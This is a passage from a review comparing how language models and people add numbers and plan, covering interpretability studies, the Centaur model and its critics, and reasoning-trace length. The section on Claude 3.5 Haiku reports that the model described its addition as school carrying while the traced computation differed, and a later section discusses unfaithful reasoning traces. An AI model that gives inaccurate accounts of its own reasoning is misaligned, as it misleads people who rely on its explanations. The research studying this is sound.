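On the third circle, the angles add up to 540°, which is one and a half turns. The school method would carry the full turn as a 1, but this method discards it because the circle of 100 and the line already contain information about the tens.

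Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the network's real activations for a number with an idealised version of the helix. On addition in GPT-J, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the fit wasn't just due to the formula's flexibility. Attention copies the two helices to the last token, then layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important units with values from their formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

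They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so the use of the trigonometric identities remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A unit that reads the circle of 10 could respond to sums that end in 5, and one that reads the line could respond to sums within a range. The accounts differ on whether these units take part in one coherent algorithm or are separate rules whose effects add up. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

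The rules seem to be general. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use a common core of units for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected the answer in more than 97% of addition and subtraction cases.

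### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They trained a substitute network to imitate the model's feedforward layers using "features", which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then followed how the features affected one another and found two main kinds of path:

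- **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The last-digit and rough-size paths together determine the answer without a carry. If the rough estimate of 92 is right to within 5, the sum is between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The last-digit path resembles the table of one-digit sums that people memorise, while the rough-size path has no counterpart in the school method. If the estimate were about 10 too low, the model would answer 85, but a person who forgot to carry would also get 85, so either procedure could produce this mistake.

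The researchers checked the paths by changing features in the model. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the 9 in the tens place and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

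When they asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens". This describes the school method, not the paths they had traced. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. The model gave its description after the answer, so the carrying it mentions could not have helped to produce 95.

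The evidence for the three accounts compares as follows:

| Account | Main model | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama3-8B | The selected parts keep 96% of performance; 91% of the important units fit a rule |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | An idealised helix has 86% of the effect of the real activations; formulas for units keep about 75% of performance |
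| Two paths (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changes to features mostly have the expected effects; no overall percentage for addition |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which account is best. The 96%, for instance, shows that the researchers found the right parts of the network, but it doesn't measure how much of what those parts do is explained by their rules. Anthropic's substitute network is also imperfect, as the largest version for Haiku reproduced the layers' outputs with an average error of about 22%.

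### Longer numbers

Nikankin and colleagues pointed out that human methods depend on splitting a number into digits, and that models with single-digit tokens might therefore work differently. There was already some evidence from small networks. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers handled the digit positions in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions.

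Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, which gives each digit its own token, adds three 10-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. The researchers found that its activations encode both the current column's sum and a continuous quantity called the carry potential. This is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on.

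In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digit of the sum, 651, is therefore 5 + 1 = 6.

If a model estimates this quantity with some error, it should make mistakes mostly when the quantity is close to a whole number, and Qwen3-4B did. Its errors fitted a formula in which the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. Under this formula, the model would miss the carry about a third of the time at a potential of 1.02, but almost never at 1.5. Pushing the last layer's activations towards a higher carry raised the next digit, and a smaller push was enough when the potential was near a threshold.

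Carries were the main source of error. The model got 86% of digits right. When the researchers recalculated each digit using the column sum from the model's activations and the true carry, 96% were right. When they used the true column sum and the carry from the activations, 90.5% were right. So this model has the school method's variables, but it represents the carry as a graded quantity. The study doesn't trace how earlier layers compute the carry.

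Larger models made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error were common. In one, the model lined up the numbers wrongly. In the other, it carried from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together, these errors accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

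The school method should not fail more often at 10 than at 15, since both require carrying a 1. A graded estimate like Qwen's would be expected to produce errors that cluster at 9 and 10, though nobody looked inside these models to check. The errors in such columns seemed to occur independently. In random sums, about 19 columns in 100 add up to 9 or 10, so a 1% chance of error in each of those columns would make about one 100-digit sum in six wrong. GPT-5 did best when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three.

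Training seems to be part of the problem. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a method for addition directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The new weights line up the digits, determine which columns produce a carry and which pass one on, and use this to compute the digits of the answer. In all ten attempts, the edited model got every sum in the test right, at every length. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model and a version trained further on the same practice material both lost accuracy as the numbers grew. The written method can fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9. It uses the columns and carries taught in school, but works out many carries in parallel.

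### Writing the sum out

A model that writes out its working before it answers can use the school method in its text. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct carries in its written working and internally when it adds numbers with two, four or six digits. The model typically worked through the columns in words, stating the carry from each column and adding it to the next.

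Dalton first looked for the carry inside the network, and a simple classifier could read it from the activations. To test whether the model used it, Dalton took pairs of sums that differed in one carry and swapped the activations that seemed to encode it, an intervention used to test for causal abstraction. If the model used the carry encoded there, the swap should have changed one digit of the answer and no others. The more successful of two methods did this in 12.5% of 64 pairs, and the other never did. The model may spread the carry over many activations, or encode it in a way that these methods can't capture, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks an internal carry.

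Dalton then blocked the model's access to parts of its own text. Blocking only the statement that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement, perhaps because the model could still find the carry in the previous statement. Blocking both statements changed the digit in that column significantly more often than blocking a random pair, which is evidence that the model uses what it writes. However, blocking both also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry may not explain the whole effect.

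On sums the model finished both with and without written working, the working raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Two versions from earlier stages of training did not benefit significantly from their own working, but all three versions did better when Dalton gave them the final version's text. The final stage of training seems to have improved the text the model writes more than its ability to use that text.

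A model's written working shows the steps from column to column, but not how the model adds the digits within each column. If the model writes that 6 + 9 is 15, it still has to produce the 15 within its forward passes, perhaps by the kind of lookup found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

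## Do matching answers and matching effort show a shared procedure?

Matching answers and matching effort do not by themselves show a shared procedure. Language models can predict people's choices in many psychology experiments, and reasoning models tend to write more about the problems that take people longest. These results rule out some explanations of how the models work, such as looking up each answer in a table that takes the same time for every problem. But two systems can make the same choices by different methods, and both may slow down on the same problems because these take more work by any method.

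### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to match human answers is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. In some experiments, for example, people repeatedly chose between slot machines, and the text records each choice and its payout. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, 0.15% as many.

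The researchers kept a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. A perfect predictor would score 0. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialised models from cognitive science 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because they used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur, by contrast, was given each person's earlier choices.

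Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in new experiments. Its training data included a treasure hunt with spaceships, and it still predicted people's choices better than a specialised model when the story used magic carpets instead. It also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although the researchers had excluded all logic experiments from its training data.

Centaur's outputs also helped to predict how long people took to choose. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when their choice is more uncertain. The researchers measured Centaur's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the options, and this measure predicted nearly 4 million response times better than the same measure from Llama or the specialised models. But Centaur uses the same number of layers for an easy choice as for a hard one. The predicted times come from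 a formula applied to its outputs, so they aren't evidence that Centaur and people go through similar steps.

### Criticisms of Centaur

#### Predicting choices and making them

A model can predict a person's next choice without capturing why they make it. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, but the odds swap after 50 rounds. If the person picks A for 55 rounds and B for the rest, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the same model played the game itself, it would pick one machine forever, because it ignores the payouts.

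*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a game like this to compare Centaur's predictions with its play. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, though the choices came from a simple learning model rather than from people. When Centaur played alone, it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur was much worse than people at detecting when the rule had changed and at sticking to the right rule.

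Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, in a game where players choose between two machines and get either one free choice or six. They found that Centaur earned about as much as people did and had a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine. People explore more when they have six choices, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond to the number of choices as people do. Both findings may be correct, since the two groups used different measures.

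#### Missing instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the participants' instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and it also did so when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. On two tasks, it did so even when the text contained only a list of choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

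Centaur's predictions got worse after each of these changes, so it makes some use of the context. The instruction to answer J is also a doubtful test of understanding, because Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict what people did, and the rest of the text showed that these people had not followed the instruction. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the findings do not refute the general approach but "shift the burden of proof". Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions before it published the article.

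#### Missing limits

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly in a test of short-term memory, while most people can hold only a handful. Centaur can therefore use methods that no person could carry out without paper, even on tasks where its answers look human.

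#### Missing theory

Several critics argue that even accurate predictions would not explain the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur offers no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test based only on outputs could rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. Block's conversation machine illustrates this problem.

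Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. In an example from the Centaur paper, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked a version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur.

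The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but the suggested strategy did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but that a more reliable expert had liked. They therefore replaced the tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new model fitted as well as Centaur. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues have since developed this into a method that repeatedly refines a readable model until it predicts almost as well as Centaur.

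A readable model that fits people's choices very well may still not show which procedure they used. One of the model's two scores counts all four experts equally, and the other gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal average of the two scores is the same as a single sum with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. A person could score each product twice and average the results, or add up the weighted ratings once, and would make the same choices either way. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules of thumb instead of using a weighted sum, but the weighted sum they rejected had different weights from this one.

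### The cost of thinking

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to imitate people, so one would expect it to resemble them. Reasoning models are language models that engineers have trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Nobody designed them to write more on the problems that people find more demanding. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compared the length of this text, called the reasoning trace, with the time people needed.

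Volunteers and DeepSeek-R1 worked on problems from seven reasoning tasks. The researchers measured the model's effort in tokens because its running time depends heavily on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

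In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compared the number of tokens a reasoning model used on each problem with human response times. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation. Across tasks the correlation was 0.97, but that figure compares the averages of only seven tasks. They found a similar pattern in five other reasoning models.

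Three letters in the journal that published the study, *PNAS*, disputed what these correlations imply, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

#### Verbosity

Vankov and colleagues questioned whether the models need the text they write. They varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the traces. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, though people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, so models learn to write more about harder problems.

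De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect several aspects of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang, who cite this reply, think long traces for sums like 2 + 2 are a floor effect, and that trace length does increase with difficulty.

How much the reasoning trace matters probably depends on the problem. Reasoning models do far worse on harder mathematics without it, as He and colleagues found. If a model can solve an easier problem without a trace, the length of any trace it writes is a poor measure of the work the problem required.

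Hu and Wang describe a 2026 study that also gives some evidence against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. It examined smaller models that had learned from the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. If imitating long solutions were enough to produce the match, we would expect a smaller drop.

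#### Unfaithful traces

In a letter, Y. Hu argued that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without accurately recording how it computes the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can reflect the effort of thinking even if its text does not record that thinking accurately. People can also describe their own thinking inaccurately, but we can still measure how long they took.

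De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language. This defends the measure of effort but gives up the written steps as direct evidence about the procedure. Since those may not be the steps the model actually takes, researchers have to look for the real ones in its activations.

#### From correlation to mechanism

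Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism, using the analogy of a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but the bird flies and the car rolls.

De Varda and colleagues accept that they have not shown a shared algorithm. They place the match at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system should use limited resources. If thinking uses up those resources, it makes sense to do more of it on problems where it helps more. A person and a model could both follow this principle while taking entirely different steps. The correlation still needs an explanation, but by the researchers' own account it is not evidence of strong equivalence.

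### Why different algorithms slow down together

Selection sort and merge sort have almost no steps in common, yet both need more comparisons for longer lists:

| Numbers in the list | Selection sort | Merge sort, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 |
| 32 | 496 | 129 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 321 |

The correlation between the last two columns is above 0.999 on a logarithmic scale, which Hu and Wang also use. A longer list makes the problem harder for both algorithms. Similarly, a logic problem with more premises gives any solver more to read and combine, whatever its method.

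The correlation also does not show the clearest difference between the two algorithms, which is how fast the number of comparisons grows. Each time the list doubles, selection sort needs about four times as many comparisons, while merge sort needs less than three times as many. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Pylyshyn's test would reveal the difference because it compares how the number of steps grows.

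Timing is more informative when two problems are equally hard by one procedure but not by another. For example, 39 + 47 and 35 + 46 each need one carry, so they should take about equally long by the school method. Someone who rounds should find the first easier, because 39 is close to 40. If a solver took equally long on both sums across many such pairs, that would be evidence against rounding. It would not establish the school method, since other procedures might also take equally long on both. Anderson's argument that different representations can produce the same reaction times would also apply.

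### Tests in 2026

#### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how hard a model is told to think. They ran two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six of the original tasks at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within tasks also stayed nearly the same.

However, the setting barely changed the length of the traces, especially in arithmetic. Hu and Wang point out in their methods that a stable match would be uninformative in that case. They still interpret the result as a sign that training, not the setting, determines how much a model writes about each problem. They may be right, but the experiment couldn't show whether the match survives a real change in effort.

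Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They checked whether the models wrote more for subtraction than for addition, for sums with a carry than without, for three numbers than for two, and for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers. The difference was in the same direction as in people in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons, each repeated at three similar settings. Carrying slowed people significantly when the problems were in numerals but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b also wrote significantly more for carrying only when the problems were in numerals.

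This pattern fits the school method better than a general habit of writing a lot. But the extra tokens could just be the words the model uses to mention the carry. If so, the text is better evidence of the method than its length, and researchers would still need to test whether the model uses what it wrote.

#### Failed attempts

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, the models tended to write longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones.

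Wang suggests that people stop when they no longer expect to make progress, while models may continue as if further work were worthwhile. Some people seemed to give up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the typical person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Failed model traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length. Alternatively, training may have rewarded the models for features of longer answers.

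The data have one attempt per model at each puzzle, so they compare different models and can't show that any one model writes more when it fails. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning, but when Wang analysed people and models separately on a task about relations between items, successful attempts were longer in both groups. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task.

Nevertheless, in the ARC result, people and models roughly agree on which puzzles take more effort but seem to have different rules for when to stop. A stopping rule is part of a procedure, so effort can correlate across problems even when the procedures differ in an important way.

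#### Abductive reasoning

A model might write more about some problems because it recognises their form. For example, some forms of syllogism are harder than others, and a model could learn to produce a longer trace whenever it sees a harder form. To avoid this, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used problems that ask for the best explanation of what happened. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is that the phone rang.

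Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such problems, with 40 problems per person. After Arthur removed the effect of problem length, which adds reading time, the correlations between human times and token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. The match therefore extends to problems whose form does not reveal how hard they are. But the correlation was also 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and this was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Even without formal cues, the difficulty does not have to come from a shared way of searching, because any method that weighs two explanations may take longer to decide when they are almost equally plausible.

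People and models also tended to get the same problems wrong. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur argues that the models must be reasoning about the problems, because a model that had memorised the answers would get nearly all of them right. This is a fair argument against memorisation, but it doesn't show what kind of reasoning the models use. With two options, 47.8% is slightly worse than guessing, so some of these problems may have a misleading or debatable official answer that solvers with very different methods would miss.

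## How do people plan, and do reasoning models search the same way?

People plan by imagining a few promising sequences of actions and judging where each would lead. They look further ahead with practice and when a problem requires it. Reasoning models write out similar sequences before they choose. But in the board game where researchers have compared the two most closely, the models did not look as far ahead as people, and the models' choices depended mostly on the first step of each sequence. Despite this difference in procedure, the best language models now perform as well as the best specialised planning programs on a demanding set of problems.

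### The planning problem

Planning means choosing an action by working out what sequences of actions would lead to. A planning problem consists of

- a set of states, including a starting state s₀;
- a set of actions, each available only in some states;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s;
- a set of goal states.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state s₀ to a goal state. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses a standard notation in which a state is a list of conditions, each true or false. Driving a truck from Paris to London requires "the truck is in Paris" to be true. The action makes that condition false and "the truck is in London" true. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, so 20 conditions allow about a million.

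The obvious way to find a plan is to try every sequence of actions. These sequences form a tree, with the starting state at the root and a branch for each available action. If every state allows b actions, there are bᵈ sequences of d actions. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. A player has about 35 options early in the game. The table compares looking at all of them with looking at only three at each turn:

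| Moves ahead | 35 options per turn | 3 options per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 81 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 729 |

By Pylyshyn's estimate of mental operations, a person could look at no more than 50 positions a second. At that rate, looking at every sequence of six moves would take more than a year. With only three options per turn, it would take 15 seconds.

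### Why every planner has to cut corners

Trying every sequence of actions is wasteful, but computer scientists believe that no method is fast on all planning problems. Bylander proved that determining whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

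The proof turns Turing machines into planning problems. For example, the first rule of the adding machine from the first section, applied to square 1 of the tape, becomes an action with three preconditions: the machine is in state 1, the head is on square 1, and square 1 contains a 1. The action makes all three false. Afterward, the machine is in state 2, the head is on square 2, and square 1 contains a 0. The planning problem has one such action for every rule and every square in a limited stretch of tape, and its goal is "the machine has halted". A plan exists exactly when the machine halts within that stretch. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore be a fast way to predict whether any given machine with limited memory halts.

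The other half of the proof shows that planning needs only modest memory, even though the shortest plan for 20 conditions can have up to 1,048,575 steps. To check whether a plan of that length connects two states, a program can try every possible halfway state and check the two halves separately, splitting each half again in the same way. It stores only about 20 halfway states at a time, but it tries an enormous number of combinations.

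No polynomial-time method can solve all planning problems unless P equals PSPACE, which few computer scientists believe (Helmert and Röger, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Planning*). By Merrill and Sabharwal's results, the same limit applies to a transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought. Planning is still PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is NP-hard, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) lists its exact complexity as open.

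Bylander concluded that an intractable theory can't explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. A real planner must use methods that work on most problems, or on one kind. For example, it can ignore moves that look bad, or stop after a few moves and estimate how good the position is. Some problems also have shortcuts. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Universality does not determine which of these methods a network uses.

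### How people play four-in-a-row

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of human planning. They chose four-in-a-row because its rules are simple enough to model, yet it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many to search exhaustively. Their search model has two main parts, one that evaluates positions and one that looks ahead.

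To evaluate a position, the model counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a line with room to become four. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, write the value of a position s for black as

V(s) = centre score + c_black × Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, black) − c_white × Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, white) + noise

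Here fᵢ is the number of patterns of type i that a player has, and wᵢ is that type's weight. The centre score rewards pieces near the middle of the board. The multiplier c equals a constant C for the player about to move and 1 for the other, since a threat is worth more to a player who can carry it out immediately. Suppose a three-in-a-row has weight 3, a pair has weight 1, and C is 1.5. If black has one three-in-a-row and white has two pairs, these patterns are worth 1.5 × 3 − 2 = 2.5 to black when it is black's turn, but 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0 when it is white's.

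The model looks ahead by best-first search, which means it always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. In one example, black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first, and white's best reply reduces its value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model extends that one next. It also prunes any move whose value is too far below that of the best move. After each round of search, the model has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the move with the highest value.

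The model also imitates human mistakes. Before each move, it randomly leaves out some patterns to represent lapses of attention. In the laboratory sessions, people's estimated rate of overlooking a pattern was about one in five. The model also has a small chance of making a completely random move.

#### Does the model describe the steps?

The researchers fitted the model to each of 40 players, then used it to predict moves they had left out of the fitting. Its top prediction was right 41% of the time. This is only evidence about which moves people chose, but the researchers also tested the model against signs of how people chose them. Its search trees predicted how long people took over each move, with an average correlation of 0.35. The squares it searched resembled the squares people looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers also tried 22 alternative models, and those that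 left out look-ahead or lapses of attention fitted people's choices less well.

The search model still misses part of what people do. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained a neural network to predict human moves using almost 11 million games from a mobile app. The network typically assigned about 1.35 times as much probability as the search model did to the move a person made. Changing how the search model weights defence closed about a tenth of this gap. Like Centaur, the network predicts better but doesn't provide a readable procedure.

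#### What changes with practice

Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth, which is the length of the best line of play according to the fitted model, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They also overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of the mobile app.

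Deeper search is only part of what makes a better player. In a separate experiment with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned more deeply when they had more time but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from look-ahead or from recognising patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two are connected. Stronger players were better at reconstructing the relevant patterns from memory, which may let them evaluate positions faster and so search further in the same time.

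Brain injuries give some independent support for separating these components. Holton and colleagues tested ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. They played worse than both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. In the fitted model, this was because they planned less deeply and overlooked more patterns.

The estimated depths, typically 4 to 6 moves, are less certain than the trend and higher than what players reported. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop, and a more human stopping rule lowers the estimates. The model also adds noise at every step, so the later moves in a line are less definite than the first few.

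### How far ahead people look depends on the problem

People seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem, rather than always planning 4 to 6 moves ahead. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people phone puzzles in which they had to draw a path through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by going to the nearest gem each time. Others led to a dead end unless the player considered several gems at once, for example five. The researchers compared people's paths with those of eight planning programs, which considered from one to eight gems at a time. They used data from 65 people, up to the point where each person first backtracked. At each level of difficulty, the program that best matched people was the one that considered the minimum number of gems needed to solve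 the puzzle. This suggests that people judge how much planning a puzzle needs before they start, although similar paths do not prove that they compared routes in the way the programs did.

In unfamiliar games, people may hardly look ahead at all. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented or adapted 121 board games in which players place pieces on a grid. In one experiment, 302 people played a selection of them against each other, one round per game. The researchers compared three models of how they chose their 9,892 moves:

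- the Intuitive Gamer, which considers each possible move, looks only at the position right after it, and asks how far the move advances its own goal and blocks the opponent's;
- the Expert Gamer, which searches about five moves deep and has a more sophisticated way of evaluating positions, much like the model of van Opheusden and colleagues;
- the Random Gamer, which picks any legal move.

The Intuitive Gamer predicted people's moves best overall and was the best explanation in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and in games where a player loses by completing a line. Towards the end of a game, models that searched more deeply did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer, perhaps because fewer moves remained to consider.

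Another 238 people judged how fair the games were before playing any. The Intuitive Gamer accounted for 81% of the variation in their judgements when it simulated about six complete games against itself, compared with 65% for the Expert Gamer. Its method is also about 700 times faster than the Expert Gamer's.

Even when people search, they leave out many possible moves. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes an experiment on the endings of similar games, in which participants could try out moves on a practice board before committing to one. They tried only a limited number, even on boards where far more were possible. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible, which saved effort but made them miss the opponent's winning moves.

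There is no single human planning procedure to compare a network with. A person may look one move ahead in a new game and several moves ahead in it a week later. Anyone who claims that a network plans like a person needs to specify the person and their stage of learning.

### A network that learns when to think

If planning takes time, a planner also has to decide when it is worthwhile. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) studied this in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, using a small recurrent network of 100 units. The network had to find a hidden reward in a 4 × 4 maze, then return to it from random starting points as many times as possible in 20 seconds. If it left one side of the maze, it re-entered on the opposite side.

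At each step, the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or generate a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. To generate a rollout, it chose a move, predicted the result, and chose the next move from there. It then received the imagined path as an extra input, along with a prediction of whether the path reached the goal. A rollout took 30% as long as a real move, so it was worth doing only if it saved more than that amount of time on average.

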